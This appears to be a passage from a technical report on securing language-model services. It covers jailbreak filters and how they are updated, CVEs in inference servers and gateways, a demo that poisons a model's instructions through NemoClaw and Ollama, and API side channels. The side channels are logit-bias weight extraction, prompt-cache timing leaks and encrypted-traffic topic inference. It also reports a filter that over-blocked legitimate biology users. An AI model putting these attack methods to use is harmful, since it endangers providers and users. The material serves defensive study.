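In ordinary security, the closest equivalent to a filter is the virtual patch. *Virtual Patching Best Practices*, from the web security non-profit OWASP, traces the term to vendors of intrusion-prevention systems. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* describes a layer that intercepts attempts to exploit a known flaw without changing the application's code. Vercel's firewall rules for the React flaw worked this way. OWASP advises blocking the known route while preparing a permanent fix, and warns that a small change to an attack can get it past a rule.

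A jailbreak filter differs from a firewall rule in two ways. A firewall rule is normally needed only for the days or weeks until the code is fixed, but a jailbreak may have no permanent fix, so the filter may have to stay. Harmful requests can also be worded in almost any way, so the filter usually has to be a trained classifier, which blocks some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones.

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the network company Cisco that uses both kinds of defence. When a new attack appears, analysts first write a text-matching rule, whose effects are fairly predictable, and check it against a large store of past prompts. Retraining and releasing the classifier takes days to weeks. The new version first runs in shadow mode, where it examines real traffic but blocks nothing, and the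 old version stays available in case of trouble. Cisco takes these precautions because security vendors' updates have sometimes blocked legitimate activity on a huge scale. The paper gives no figures for how many attacks the system stops.

### Updating a filter after a new attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a developer can learn from a single successful attack. For each of six kinds of jailbreak, they had a language model write about 1,000 variations of one such attack, then retrained a filter on them. Attack success fell by 99.6% for the same kinds of attack and by 93.6% for altered versions, with only a small increase in refusals of harmless requests. Without the variations, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% with them. Text-matching rules worked well against the original attacks but much less well against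 altered ones.

Real attacks change over months. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled dated jailbreaks and ordinary chats from 2023 in *JailbreaksOverTime* and trained a filter on the first month. The filter missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels, reduced the share missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, while the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. This works only if attacks change gradually, because if the filter labels a completely new attack harmless, the next round of training reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the filter.

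The most detailed evidence from a working product comes from the Chinese security company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that has updated its filter since April 2026. Staff confirm that a new threat is getting through and collect at least 30 examples. AI agents then generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and retrain the filter. A new version qualifies for release only if its combined score for missed threats and false alarms reaches 95 out of 100 on the new threat and falls by no more than five points on any earlier one.

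An update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand, not counting the time before anyone noticed the threat. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text.

Before the update on gambling, the filter caught only 42.6% of requests for help with gambling and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless requests on the subject; afterward, it caught 98.9% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. With role-play, the filter already caught 97.4% of harmful requests but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones, which the update reduced to 1.7%. Unlike the prefixes, the filter kept the improvements from earlier updates, probably because Sangfor retrains it each time from the same starting model on all the accumulated data. On six general safety tests, the largest fall over six updates was 0.24 points. However, Sangfor was testing its own product.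 The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so the results do not cover attacks spread over a long conversation.

Fully automatic detection is less reliable. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for unusual inputs and trains on them. It stopped every test attack after a median of two updates, whereas existing filters stopped as few as 12% of attacks they had not seen in training. When Ming and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, it detected no unusual inputs and so never adapted. Their own system involves a person at the start of each update, partly to stop attackers from feeding it poisoned examples.

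Sometimes a filter fails because of its design, and more examples will not help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found that Anthropic's earlier filters could miss harm because they judged requests and answers separately. The researchers built a filter that reads each answer together with its request. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on it, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old design, or roughly half the rate. After further changes, the filter flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous generation, and some of those flags will be correct. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found one method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions, although experts outside the testing programme had, with great effort, beaten an intermediate version.

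A provider may have to both tighten and loosen its filters within weeks. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to service around the start of July 2026 with a new filter that blocked a reported bypass in over 99% of cases. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many legitimate users, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

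Some filters also depend on the weights of the model they protect. Anthropic's newer design includes a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines what happens to such a classifier when the developer updates the model but keeps the old threshold for blocking. That threshold may not suit the updated model, so a repair to the weights can stop the filter from working properly.

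### When such a fix is a patch

A change outside the model's weights is a true patch if the fault was also outside them. For example, a shop's system prompt might mistakenly allow its assistant to read out other customers' orders. Correcting the prompt and cutting off the assistant's access to those orders removes the vulnerability.

Most of the fixes in these experiments are mitigations, including the ones that Arif and colleagues call patches. Because the weights are unchanged, the model will still give the harmful answer if an input gets past the filter or overcomes the prefix. On a hosted service, a filter can come close to a patch for a very narrow flaw, such as a backdoor with one known trigger, but only if the provider catches the trigger in every form and from every source, including files and web pages that an agent reads. The flaw would return if anyone switched the filter off.

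Peng and colleagues point out that fast updates work well against misuse that needs many successful attempts, because the provider can respond before the damage builds up. They are a poor defence where a single answer could be disastrous, since the first success comes before the update.

### When users hold the weights

A provider that hosts a model can attach a prefix or filter on its own servers, where users cannot remove it. If the weights are downloadable, the fix is a separate file that each user can choose whether to load. Arif and colleagues present easy removal as an advantage, and it does help an operator whose fix has gone wrong. Their method also suits a company that runs a downloaded model as a public chatbot, because the prefix sits on a machine the company controls and customers cannot reach it.

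The prefix does not stop someone who downloads the model to get harmful answers, because that person can run the model without it. A developer can merge an adapter into the weights before publishing them, so that the fix is no longer a separate file, but older copies remain in circulation. Users can also train the merged weights further, which may weaken the fix. Arif and colleagues made the vulnerable models for their harmfulness test by fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions, and those models answered about 70% of harmful requests.

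## Vulnerability records: flaws in the software that serves models

Anyone who runs downloaded weights also has to run and patch the software that serves them. Four mistakes recur in that software's CVE records from 2026: missing authentication, unsafe loading of objects, memory errors, and missing limits on the memory a request can use.

### How a request reaches the model

Many companies put an API gateway between their applications and the models. LiteLLM, a popular gateway, connects applications to providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*). The gateway checks the caller's key, chooses a model and forwards the request with the provider's key, which it stores. An attacker who breaks into the gateway may therefore be able to steal the keys to several providers at once.

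If the company hosts the model itself, the request goes to an inference server. The most widely used open-source one is vLLM, with over 5.6 million installs a month, according to Luu's *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (2026). The server decodes any pictures or video, splits the text into tokens, groups the request with others and passes the group to worker processes that run the model, sometimes on several machines.

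For each token, every layer of the model computes two vectors, called a key and a value, which it uses again for all later tokens. The server keeps them in a cache to avoid repeating the work. In the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, one token takes up

$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 524{,}288 \text{ bytes}$$

or about half a megabyte. A prompt of 4,000 tokens needs about 2.1 GB. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt, so it saves a lot of computation to store the result once and share it. LMCache is a program that does this for vLLM and similar servers. It can run as a separate cache server that workers on several machines use.

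The gateway handles requests from outside callers, while workers and caches mostly exchange messages with each other. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) attributes many of the flaws to an early assumption that only trusted programs would connect. That assumption was reasonable in 2023, when most people running vLLM were researchers using their own machines, but companies now build public services on the same code.

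### Missing authentication

LMCache's cache server accepted messages from any program that could reach its network port. By default, only programs on the same machine could reach it. But a cache shared by several machines has to listen on a network address, and LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, made the server listen on all its network connections. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) points out that the address a server listened on determined whether it was exposed.

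vLLM can require an API key, but for a long time callers could get around the check. NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, traces the bypass to the web software underneath vLLM and to a library that trusted it. The flaw affected versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. LiteLLM had a similar fault in the part that connects models to outside tools, where any made-up token could open a valid session. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, confirmed that attackers could exploit this fault, CVE-2026-59822, on hundreds of gateways on the internet.

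A faulty check needs corrected code. If there is no check, the maintainers can add one, or the operator can restrict the port to trusted machines. A firewall around an LMCache server lowered the risk, but every machine inside the firewall could still run code on the server.

Some gateways check keys correctly but use a default key that anyone can look up. Shriki scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, and 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no key. Installing a new version may not help if the operator keeps the old key.

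LiteLLM also lets users with enough access write custom code for filters like those in the previous section. Shriki found that an attacker could use this feature to run code with full control of the host (CVE-2026-59821).

A shared cache has a further problem, which is keeping users' data apart. GitLab's advisory database lists a weak hash in LMCache, CVE-2026-10813. A hash is a short label computed from a longer piece of data, and the name of the faulty function, "hex_hash_to_int16", suggests that it shortens labels to 16 bits. There are only 65,536 labels of that length. The chance that at least two of $n$ items share a label is roughly

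$$1 - e^{-n^2/(2 \times 65{,}536)}$$

which reaches about 50% at 300 items. If the cache relied on such a label alone, it could reuse work computed from the wrong input. The advisory describes the attack as difficult and possible only from the same machine, so the practical risk is probably small.

### Objects that run code when a program loads them

Pickle, the Python format described earlier, can run hidden code when a program loads it. An attacker using a model file has to get someone to download it, but if a network port accepts Pickle, the attacker only has to send a message.

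In 2024, Oligo Security noticed a function called recv_pyobj in Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building AI applications. The function comes from ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs, and uses Pickle to load whatever it receives. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how developers spread this mistake from one AI project to another by copying code.

LMDeploy, another inference server, used the same function. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that its safety check did not help because LMDeploy checked the object's type only after loading the message, when any hidden code had already run. LMCache also loaded the object before checking the type of message. Similar flaws appeared in the servers SGLang and LightLLM, although that alone does not prove that their developers copied the code.

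LMCache's messages were mostly in MessagePack, a format for plain data such as numbers, text and lists. But one special type within those messages still used Pickle, which allowed a message to carry instructions for the server to run. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a partly machine-written database entry, version 0.5.6 removes Pickle and accepts only a fixed list of data types. This removes the cause of the flaw, because messages can no longer carry such instructions.

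The new version also runs LMCache's official containers as an ordinary user instead of root, the account with full control. Its example set-ups now accept connections only from the local machine. These changes limit the damage from any similar flaw. OffSeq does not list a new login requirement for the port, so operators still have good reason to keep it private.

Loading a model can also be dangerous, even when outsiders can't reach the server. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a vLLM check written as an "assert" statement, which Python drops when it runs in optimised mode. Without the check, anyone who published a malicious model on Hugging Face could run code on a server that loaded it. Version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw.

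LMDeploy's developers had permanently switched on the "trust_remote_code" option, which lets a downloaded model run its own code, without giving users a chance to refuse. *CVE-2026-46517* (2026), published in June by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed no available patch.

### Memory errors

llama.cpp is a popular program for running models on anything from a laptop to a server. It is written in C and C++, languages that let a program write directly to a memory address and leave it to the programmer to check that the address is safe. An optional part of llama.cpp, its RPC server, divides a model's work among several machines. Other machines can ask it to copy a tensor, which is an array of numbers, from one place in memory to another.

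Before copying data, the server is supposed to check that the destination is inside the memory set aside for it. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the server skipped this check when the destination tensor had zero elements. An attacker could get the address where this memory began from the server, then request a copy to a point just before it. Such a copy could crash the server or run the attacker's code, according to *CVE-2026-137567* (ThreatRoundup, 2026). A full repair has to check the destination of every copy, whatever the tensor's stated size.

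Attackers often have to guess such addresses, because operating systems place a program's memory at random locations. When a user sent vLLM a broken image, the server returned the image library's error text, which included a memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* estimates that the leak reduced the number of possible locations from 4 billion to about eight.

To run code, an attacker needed both the leak and a separate error in the JPEG 2000 decoder that vLLM used through the libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg. vLLM 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. An inference server depends on a lot of outside software like this, so its operator has to track the versions of that software as well as the server's own.

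### Requests that use up the memory

The vLLM flaw CVE-2026-116177 let an attacker stop the server with an image. Image files are compressed, so a small file can take up much more memory when a program opens it. A plain image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, takes up 7.5 GB once decoded, although the file may be about a thousandth of that size. Image libraries therefore limit the number of pixels they accept.

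vLLM's component for Nemotron-VL, a family of models that read pictures, changed this limit when it started. The change applied to the whole program, and requests that used the component could then take up memory without any bound. No login was needed. Ferris explains that the flaw only stops the service, but that restarting an expensive GPU server can be more disruptive than restarting a website, partly because some jobs cannot resume where they stopped.

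vLLM versions before 0.19.0 had a similar problem with video. They normally accepted at most 32 frames from a video, but only one of their two pieces of code for reading video enforced the limit. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026), an attacker could bypass the limit by sending frames in a format that used the other piece. A limit works best at a point that every request has to pass, before the server allocates memory.

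A malformed request can also crash a server without filling its memory. vLLM requests can include a "cache salt", a value that keeps different users' cached work separate. On servers using LMCache's multiprocess mode, one malformed salt could crash the engine. The Hacker News reports that vLLM 0.30.0, released on 22 September, fixed this.

### Whether the fix or the news comes first

The llama.cpp developers released the fixed build on 24 November, two days before VulnCheck announced the flaw. Operators who had updated by then were safe, and the rest could install the fix. But llama.cpp is open source, so an attacker could study the corrected code during those two days.

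The gap was much longer for vLLM's picture flaw. Ferris wrote on 26 October that vLLM had patched it that week, but the release notes for vLLM 0.25.0, the first fixed version, were online by 12 July. The fix was therefore available at least 15 weeks before his article. Operators who updated regularly had it without knowing they needed it, but those who updated only for announced security flaws could have remained exposed all that time.

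JFrog, the security company that found the LMCache flaw, announced it on 7 October, when every version since October 2025 was vulnerable and there was no fix. JFrog advised operators to keep the cache server's port on the local machine or a trusted network. To do this, a company that shared one cache among several machines might have had to isolate those machines or give up the shared cache. OffSeq's entry, dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as the fix. The new version changes the message format, so operators may have to update the cache server and its workers together.

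The LiteLLM flaws CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823 came to wide attention in mid-October. On 14 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* that users should patch immediately. Ten days later, the newest release contained code that stole passwords and keys for cloud services, AI providers and other machines, according to Alum (2026) in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised*. The release came through PyPI and Docker, the software's normal sources, and the malicious code ran whenever Python started.

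Alum advised operators to go back to version 1.106.2 and replace their keys. Rolling back removes the malicious program, but a thief can keep using stolen keys until the operator cancels them. Operators also have to check that the older version includes the fixes for earlier flaws. Waiting a few days before installing each new release would help against this kind of attack but leave known flaws unpatched for longer.

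| Flaw | First sign of a fix | Public report | What operators had to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-116177 | By 12 July | 26 October | Upgrade to 0.25.0 or later; until then, require a login and limit who can send pictures |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | By 16 October | 7 October | Keep the port private, then upgrade to 0.5.6 |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | 24 November | 26 November | Update to build b12658 |
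| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823 | By 14 October | By 14 October | Install the patch, but avoid the malicious 1.107.0 |

Sometimes researchers publish a flaw because the software's maintainers do not reply. Orca Security found two flaws in SGLang that let strangers run code on any server that had opened certain features to the network. Orca reported them through CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such reports, but SGLang's maintainers had not responded when the details came out. With no official patch, operators could only close off those features.

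In other cases, somebody has written a fix but the project has not yet accepted it. This was true of LMCache's weak hash, according to GitLab's entry, and of an earlier crash in llama.cpp's RPC server, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-78148* (2026) dates to 24 August. A skilled operator can apply the proposed fix by hand, but has to judge whether it is correct without the maintainers' review.

Even an official fix may come with a lot of other new code. According to Luu, vLLM's developers made 1,918 changes to its main version in June 2026. Version 0.25.0 contained 558 changes, made a new engine the default for many models and deleted an old part of the program. A company that wanted only the picture fix had to either test all these changes with its own models or make the repair itself.

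### Fixes that needed fixing

vLLM has a feature that lets callers send vectors in place of text. Some callers send them as sparse tensors, which save space by listing only the non-zero numbers and their positions. If the server doesn't check the positions, an attacker can supply one that lies outside the array and corrupt the server's memory. This flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-62164.

NixOS's *vLLM*, an entry in a Linux distribution's security tracker, records that the first repair only turned the feature off by default. Anyone who turned it back on was still vulnerable in versions before 0.13.0. Later versions checked the positions, but an attacker could still avoid the check. To run the check, vLLM switched on a setting for the whole program, loaded the tensor and then restored the old setting. According to NixOS, if two tensors were sent together, the first could finish and turn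 the check off while the server was still loading the second. Version 0.26.0 fixed this.

The picture flaw also came from changing a setting for the whole program to suit one task. Such a change can work in a test with one request but fail when a server handles several at once. Testers therefore have to send simultaneous requests to find this kind of mistake.

Another vLLM repair failed because two pieces of code read web addresses differently. vLLM can fetch a picture from an address in a request, and an attacker might use this to fetch private data from inside the company's network. Version 0.15.1 added a check to block such addresses. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25960* traces the bypass to the inconsistent reading, which let an address pass the check but lead somewhere else when the server fetched it. Version 0.17.0 fixed this. The official severity score was 5.4 out of 10, while one security firm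 estimated 9.8, so operators who patch only flaws above a certain score might have decided differently depending on which score they used.

### When the attacker has changed the model

A software flaw can give an attacker access to the model itself. In August 2026, NVIDIA patched CVE-2026-65105, a flaw in NemoClaw, its software for running AI agents. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers had used the flaw to reach Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's computer, and make lasting changes to the model's behaviour.

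They used DNS rebinding. The victim opens the attacker's web page, and the attacker then points the page's domain name at the victim's own machine. The browser still treats the name as the same website, so it may let the page's code send requests to programs on that machine. Listening only on the local machine, the standard advice for servers without a login, is therefore not always enough. The server should also reject requests addressed to an unfamiliar hostname, or require a key.

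Ollama's interface can change models as well as run them. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a study of Ollama servers open to the internet, warns that outsiders can delete models, download others or create new ones with their own instructions. An attacker may therefore be able to change what a model does by changing the instructions stored with it, without altering its weights.

Updating NemoClaw closes the route that the researchers used, but there is no reason to expect it to undo a change already saved in Ollama, the separate program that stores the model. An operator who may have been attacked should therefore also restore a clean copy of the model. The safest order is to install the update, delete the suspect model, download it again from its publisher and then check the instructions that come with it. Comparing the weights file with the original is not enough, because the instructions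 may have been changed even if the weights are intact. A company that has fine-tuned the model needs a backup from before the attack.

### How many servers are exposed

In September, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 AI endpoints, or points of access to AI services, open to the internet. Only 2% of them had an HTTP authentication gate, which asks for a login before anything else.

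An attacker could not necessarily take over the other 98%, because a service can answer a first request and still demand a key before it runs a model. Some owners may also have meant their service to be public. For comparison, Shriki's scan tested whether gateways accepted a default key or no key, and about one in ten did. That scan covered only LiteLLM, however, and programs without a built-in login would presumably do worse. Neither scan covers servers inside company networks, which an intruder could reach after breaking into another machine.

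### How soon attackers use the flaws

Good evidence on the time from disclosure to attack is scarce for AI software. One case with known dates involves Ray, which spreads machine-learning work across many computers. Ray tried to block browser requests by checking whether the User-Agent string started with "Mozilla", but requests from Firefox and Safari could get past this check. A malicious website could then use DNS rebinding to run code on a developer's machine.

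The flaw became public in November 2025. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reported in August 2026 that, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attackers were exploiting it. The attacks may have started well before the agency announced them, so the delay between disclosure and exploitation was at most nine months.

Other cases are less informative. When VulnCheck announced the llama.cpp flaw, ThreatRoundup found it neither on CISA's list of exploited flaws nor in public exploit databases, as one would expect on the first day. JFrog gave LMCache operators no way to check whether someone had already attacked their servers. The malicious LiteLLM release was an attack from the moment someone installed it. These cases are too few and too different to establish a typical delay, and operators of exposed servers cannot count on having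 months to patch.

### Counts of flaws found and fixed

More than 100,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, according to the French technology site Clubic. The number of flaws recorded for a project depends partly on the project's own rules. Valkey, a widely used database, published five security advisories in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) attributes the increase to AI tools that make flaws easier to find. In one two-week period, three researchers independently reported the same bug, which suggests that an attacker with similar tools could find it too.

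Valkey's maintainers used to request a CVE even when a bug only let a logged-in user crash the server. They have reconsidered this because such a user can often delete the data anyway. If many projects make the same change, the number of CVEs could fall while the number of bugs stays the same.

Finding flaws is also faster than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. A VulnCheck review covered by Infosecurity Magazine in November counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of the combined total was marked as fixed. Some of the reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger. Still, a small project that receives hundreds of reports has to decide which to deal with first.

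### Flaws without a record

Some reports never become CVEs. On 6 October, the day before JFrog's announcement, a GitHub user posted six more reports about LMCache, including claims that strangers could read other customers' cached data. The Hacker News found that the reports had no CVE, no fix and no confirmation from the maintainers. They may be wrong or may describe real flaws that nobody has checked. An operator who relies on a CVE scanner would not learn of them.

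Providers of hosted models can fix flaws in their own servers without telling anyone, so outsiders cannot count the flaws or learn how long each one lasted.

Flaws in weights are the hardest to find in the records. The CVE Program's rules allow an identifier for a backdoor that someone has put into a product, but the 2026 records described here all concern software. One CVE covers vLLM's unsafe loading of models, which let a malicious Hugging Face model run code. Another covers the access route through NemoClaw that researchers used to alter a model. Neither identifier would help a user recognise a bad copy of a model. To do that, a record would have to name the model, the affected version and the file's fingerprint, and point to a clean replacement.

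## Case reports: APIs that revealed too much and how providers changed them

An inference API can leak secrets even when its code has no errors. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers found three leaks in features that worked as designed. To stop such a leak, a provider has to restrict or disguise a feature that customers may rely on.

### Scores that revealed a model's width

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It calculates these scores by multiplying a list of $h$ internal numbers by a matrix of weights $W$, which has one row for each token:

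$$z = W g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ is the list of internal numbers and $z$ is the list of scores. The number $h$ is the model's hidden width, which roughly indicates its total size. The width is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. The first Llama models, for example, had widths of 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Since all the scores come from only $h$ numbers, they cannot vary freely. Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the rows of $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third score is then always the sum of the other two, whatever the prompt. However many prompts someone sends, at most two of the resulting score lists will be independent, and every other list will be a combination of those two. In a real model the limit is $h$, so someone can find the width by counting the independent lists.

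Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this to commercial models. No API they knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and also let customers add a "logit bias" to the scores of chosen tokens to make the model use them more or less often. An attacker could combine the two features. Adding a large bias $B$ to token $i$ pushes it into the top five, next to the usual favourite $R$. The two log probabilities $y_i$ and $y_R$ contain the same unknown constant, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one from the other:

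$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each request reveals four such differences, so a program can work through as much of the vocabulary as it needs.

Carlini and colleagues found the widths of two older OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for about $1 and $2. For $4 and $12, they recovered each model's whole final layer, up to an unknown linear transformation. With OpenAI's permission, they also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. Another paper from the same year, *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096, using less than $1,000 of requests.

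The direct harm was small. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, and their method cannot extract earlier layers because those layers' calculations are nonlinear.

According to the blog post accompanying *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' use of logit bias and log probabilities together. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack did not work on its models.

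At OpenAI, logit bias still affects which token the model picks but no longer changes the log probabilities that the API returns. In a developer forum thread, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reports that giving certain tokens a bias of 100 no longer restricts the list of top probabilities to those tokens. The list now shows only the tokens that the model already favoured. The change also limits outside auditors, who can use the same kind of analysis to detect when a provider has silently replaced a model.

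The change mitigated the attack by making it more expensive, but did not stop it. Without log probabilities, an attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model picks that token. The smallest bias that works equals the gap between that token's score and the highest score. The best version of this method took 3.7 requests per score, compared with 0.25 before the change. Carlini and colleagues also suggested replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would prevent the attack but stop customers from favouring tokens.

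Later work found more leaks in the same features. In exact arithmetic, logit bias reveals only the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which token wins. Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding can reveal the scores themselves. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two, such as 32. A bias that pushes two scores to around 32 can therefore produce a different winner if they started at 30 and 28 than if they started at 29.875 and 27.875, although both pairs differ by 2.

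The method recovers two exact scores in at most 52 requests under favourable conditions, including a model that always picks the top token. It worked on all 128 test inputs in each of vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. The server can prevent this by subtracting the largest score from all the scores before it adds the bias. In tests, this stopped the exact scores from leaking without changing the model's choices, but the differences between scores would still leak.

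Log probabilities can reveal information about a model or its input even without a logit bias. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) describes how to identify a model's number format from 20 log probabilities returned by a single request. It found that GPT-4 used 32-bit scores and GPT-4o a 16-bit format. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's top few scores can contain details of an image unrelated to the question asked about it.

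### Fast replies that revealed other people's prompts

An inference server that has cached the start of one prompt can reply sooner to later prompts that begin the same way. If all customers share one cache, a customer who gets an unusually fast reply can conclude that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used another account to send a prompt whose first 95% was identical. They timed 250 of these second prompts and 250 entirely new ones. They counted a speed difference as caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

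Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared a cache between all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did this for a model that turns text into vectors. For the chat models GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within each customer's organisation, as their documentation stated.

The audit also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model processes each token without using any later tokens, a design OpenAI had not disclosed. The API reused the start of earlier prompts, which works only if the model is built this way.

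Gu and colleagues could check whether someone had sent a particular text, but they could not recover an unknown prompt one token at a time, because a single extra cached token made too little difference to the timing. Repeating the measurement didn't help, since the server also caches the attacker's own guess, which makes the next reply fast whether or not the guess was right.

They reported the results to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. Gu and colleagues recommended a separate cache for each user, which would prevent any leak between users. The biggest providers still let users within an organisation share caches. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *KeyPooling* that OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic's own API by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation.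 Colleagues who share a cache could still, in principle, detect each other's prompts.

A later test suggests that the separation between organisations works. In late 2025, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no cache sharing between accounts that used the providers directly. Fireworks had shared its cache in the earlier audit, so it had probably fixed the problem by then.

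But the sharing came back when Fahey sent similar requests through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. By default, OpenRouter uses its own account with each provider, so all its customers look like one organisation. Groq's responses reported cached text in every test between two OpenRouter accounts, and OpenAI's did in 4.8% of tests. The sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

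Sun and colleagues found the same problem in 12 of 28 model listings on OpenRouter, which carried about a third of the eligible traffic. They mostly relied on the cached-token count that many APIs report with each reply, which is much more precise than timing. On one route they recovered eight consecutive pieces of a planted secret, which Gu and colleagues had been unable to do. The secret held only 16 bits, about as much information as a five-digit number, and other routes lacked the conditions for this attack.

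A large relay cannot always give each customer a separate cache, because Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation. Sun and colleagues suggest adding a label based on the customer's identity after the public part of the prompt, such as a coding tool's standard instructions. Customers could then share the cached public part but nothing that follows it. In their model, this raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

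According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, text read from the cache costs customers 2.5% to 10% of the normal input price, depending on the model. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep most of the benefit of caching because strangers rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. This is less true of coding agents. The public agent prompts that Sun and colleagues collected began with 1,559 to 8,794 tokens that any user of the same tool could reproduce.

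A provider could instead keep a shared cache and hide its effect on speed. If replies that used the cache always waited as long as the others, customers would lose the extra speed but the provider would still save computation. Random delays would slow replies less on average, but an attacker can average them out. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) considers an attacker who sends many extra requests alongside the one being tested and compares those finishing just before it with those finishing just after. Let $s$ be the difference in timing that the provider wants to hide, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the random delays, and $k$ the number of requests in each group. For the noise in the comparison to be at least as large as $s$, the delays must satisfy

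$$\sigma \ge s\sqrt{k/2}$$

With 200 requests in each group, the delays would have to vary by ten times the timing difference they are meant to hide. *Mirage* (2026) proposes delaying only the replies to requests that look like an attack, so that they take nearly as long as the slowest uncached reply. Ordinary customers would still get fast cached replies, but the defence works only if the provider recognises the attack.

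### Encrypted replies that revealed their topic

Most chat services send a reply a few words at a time, so the user can start reading before the model has finished. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each message, which is the size of the original text plus a constant. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can record the sizes and the pauses between messages.

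In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether this was enough to identify a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic to tell the two kinds of question apart.

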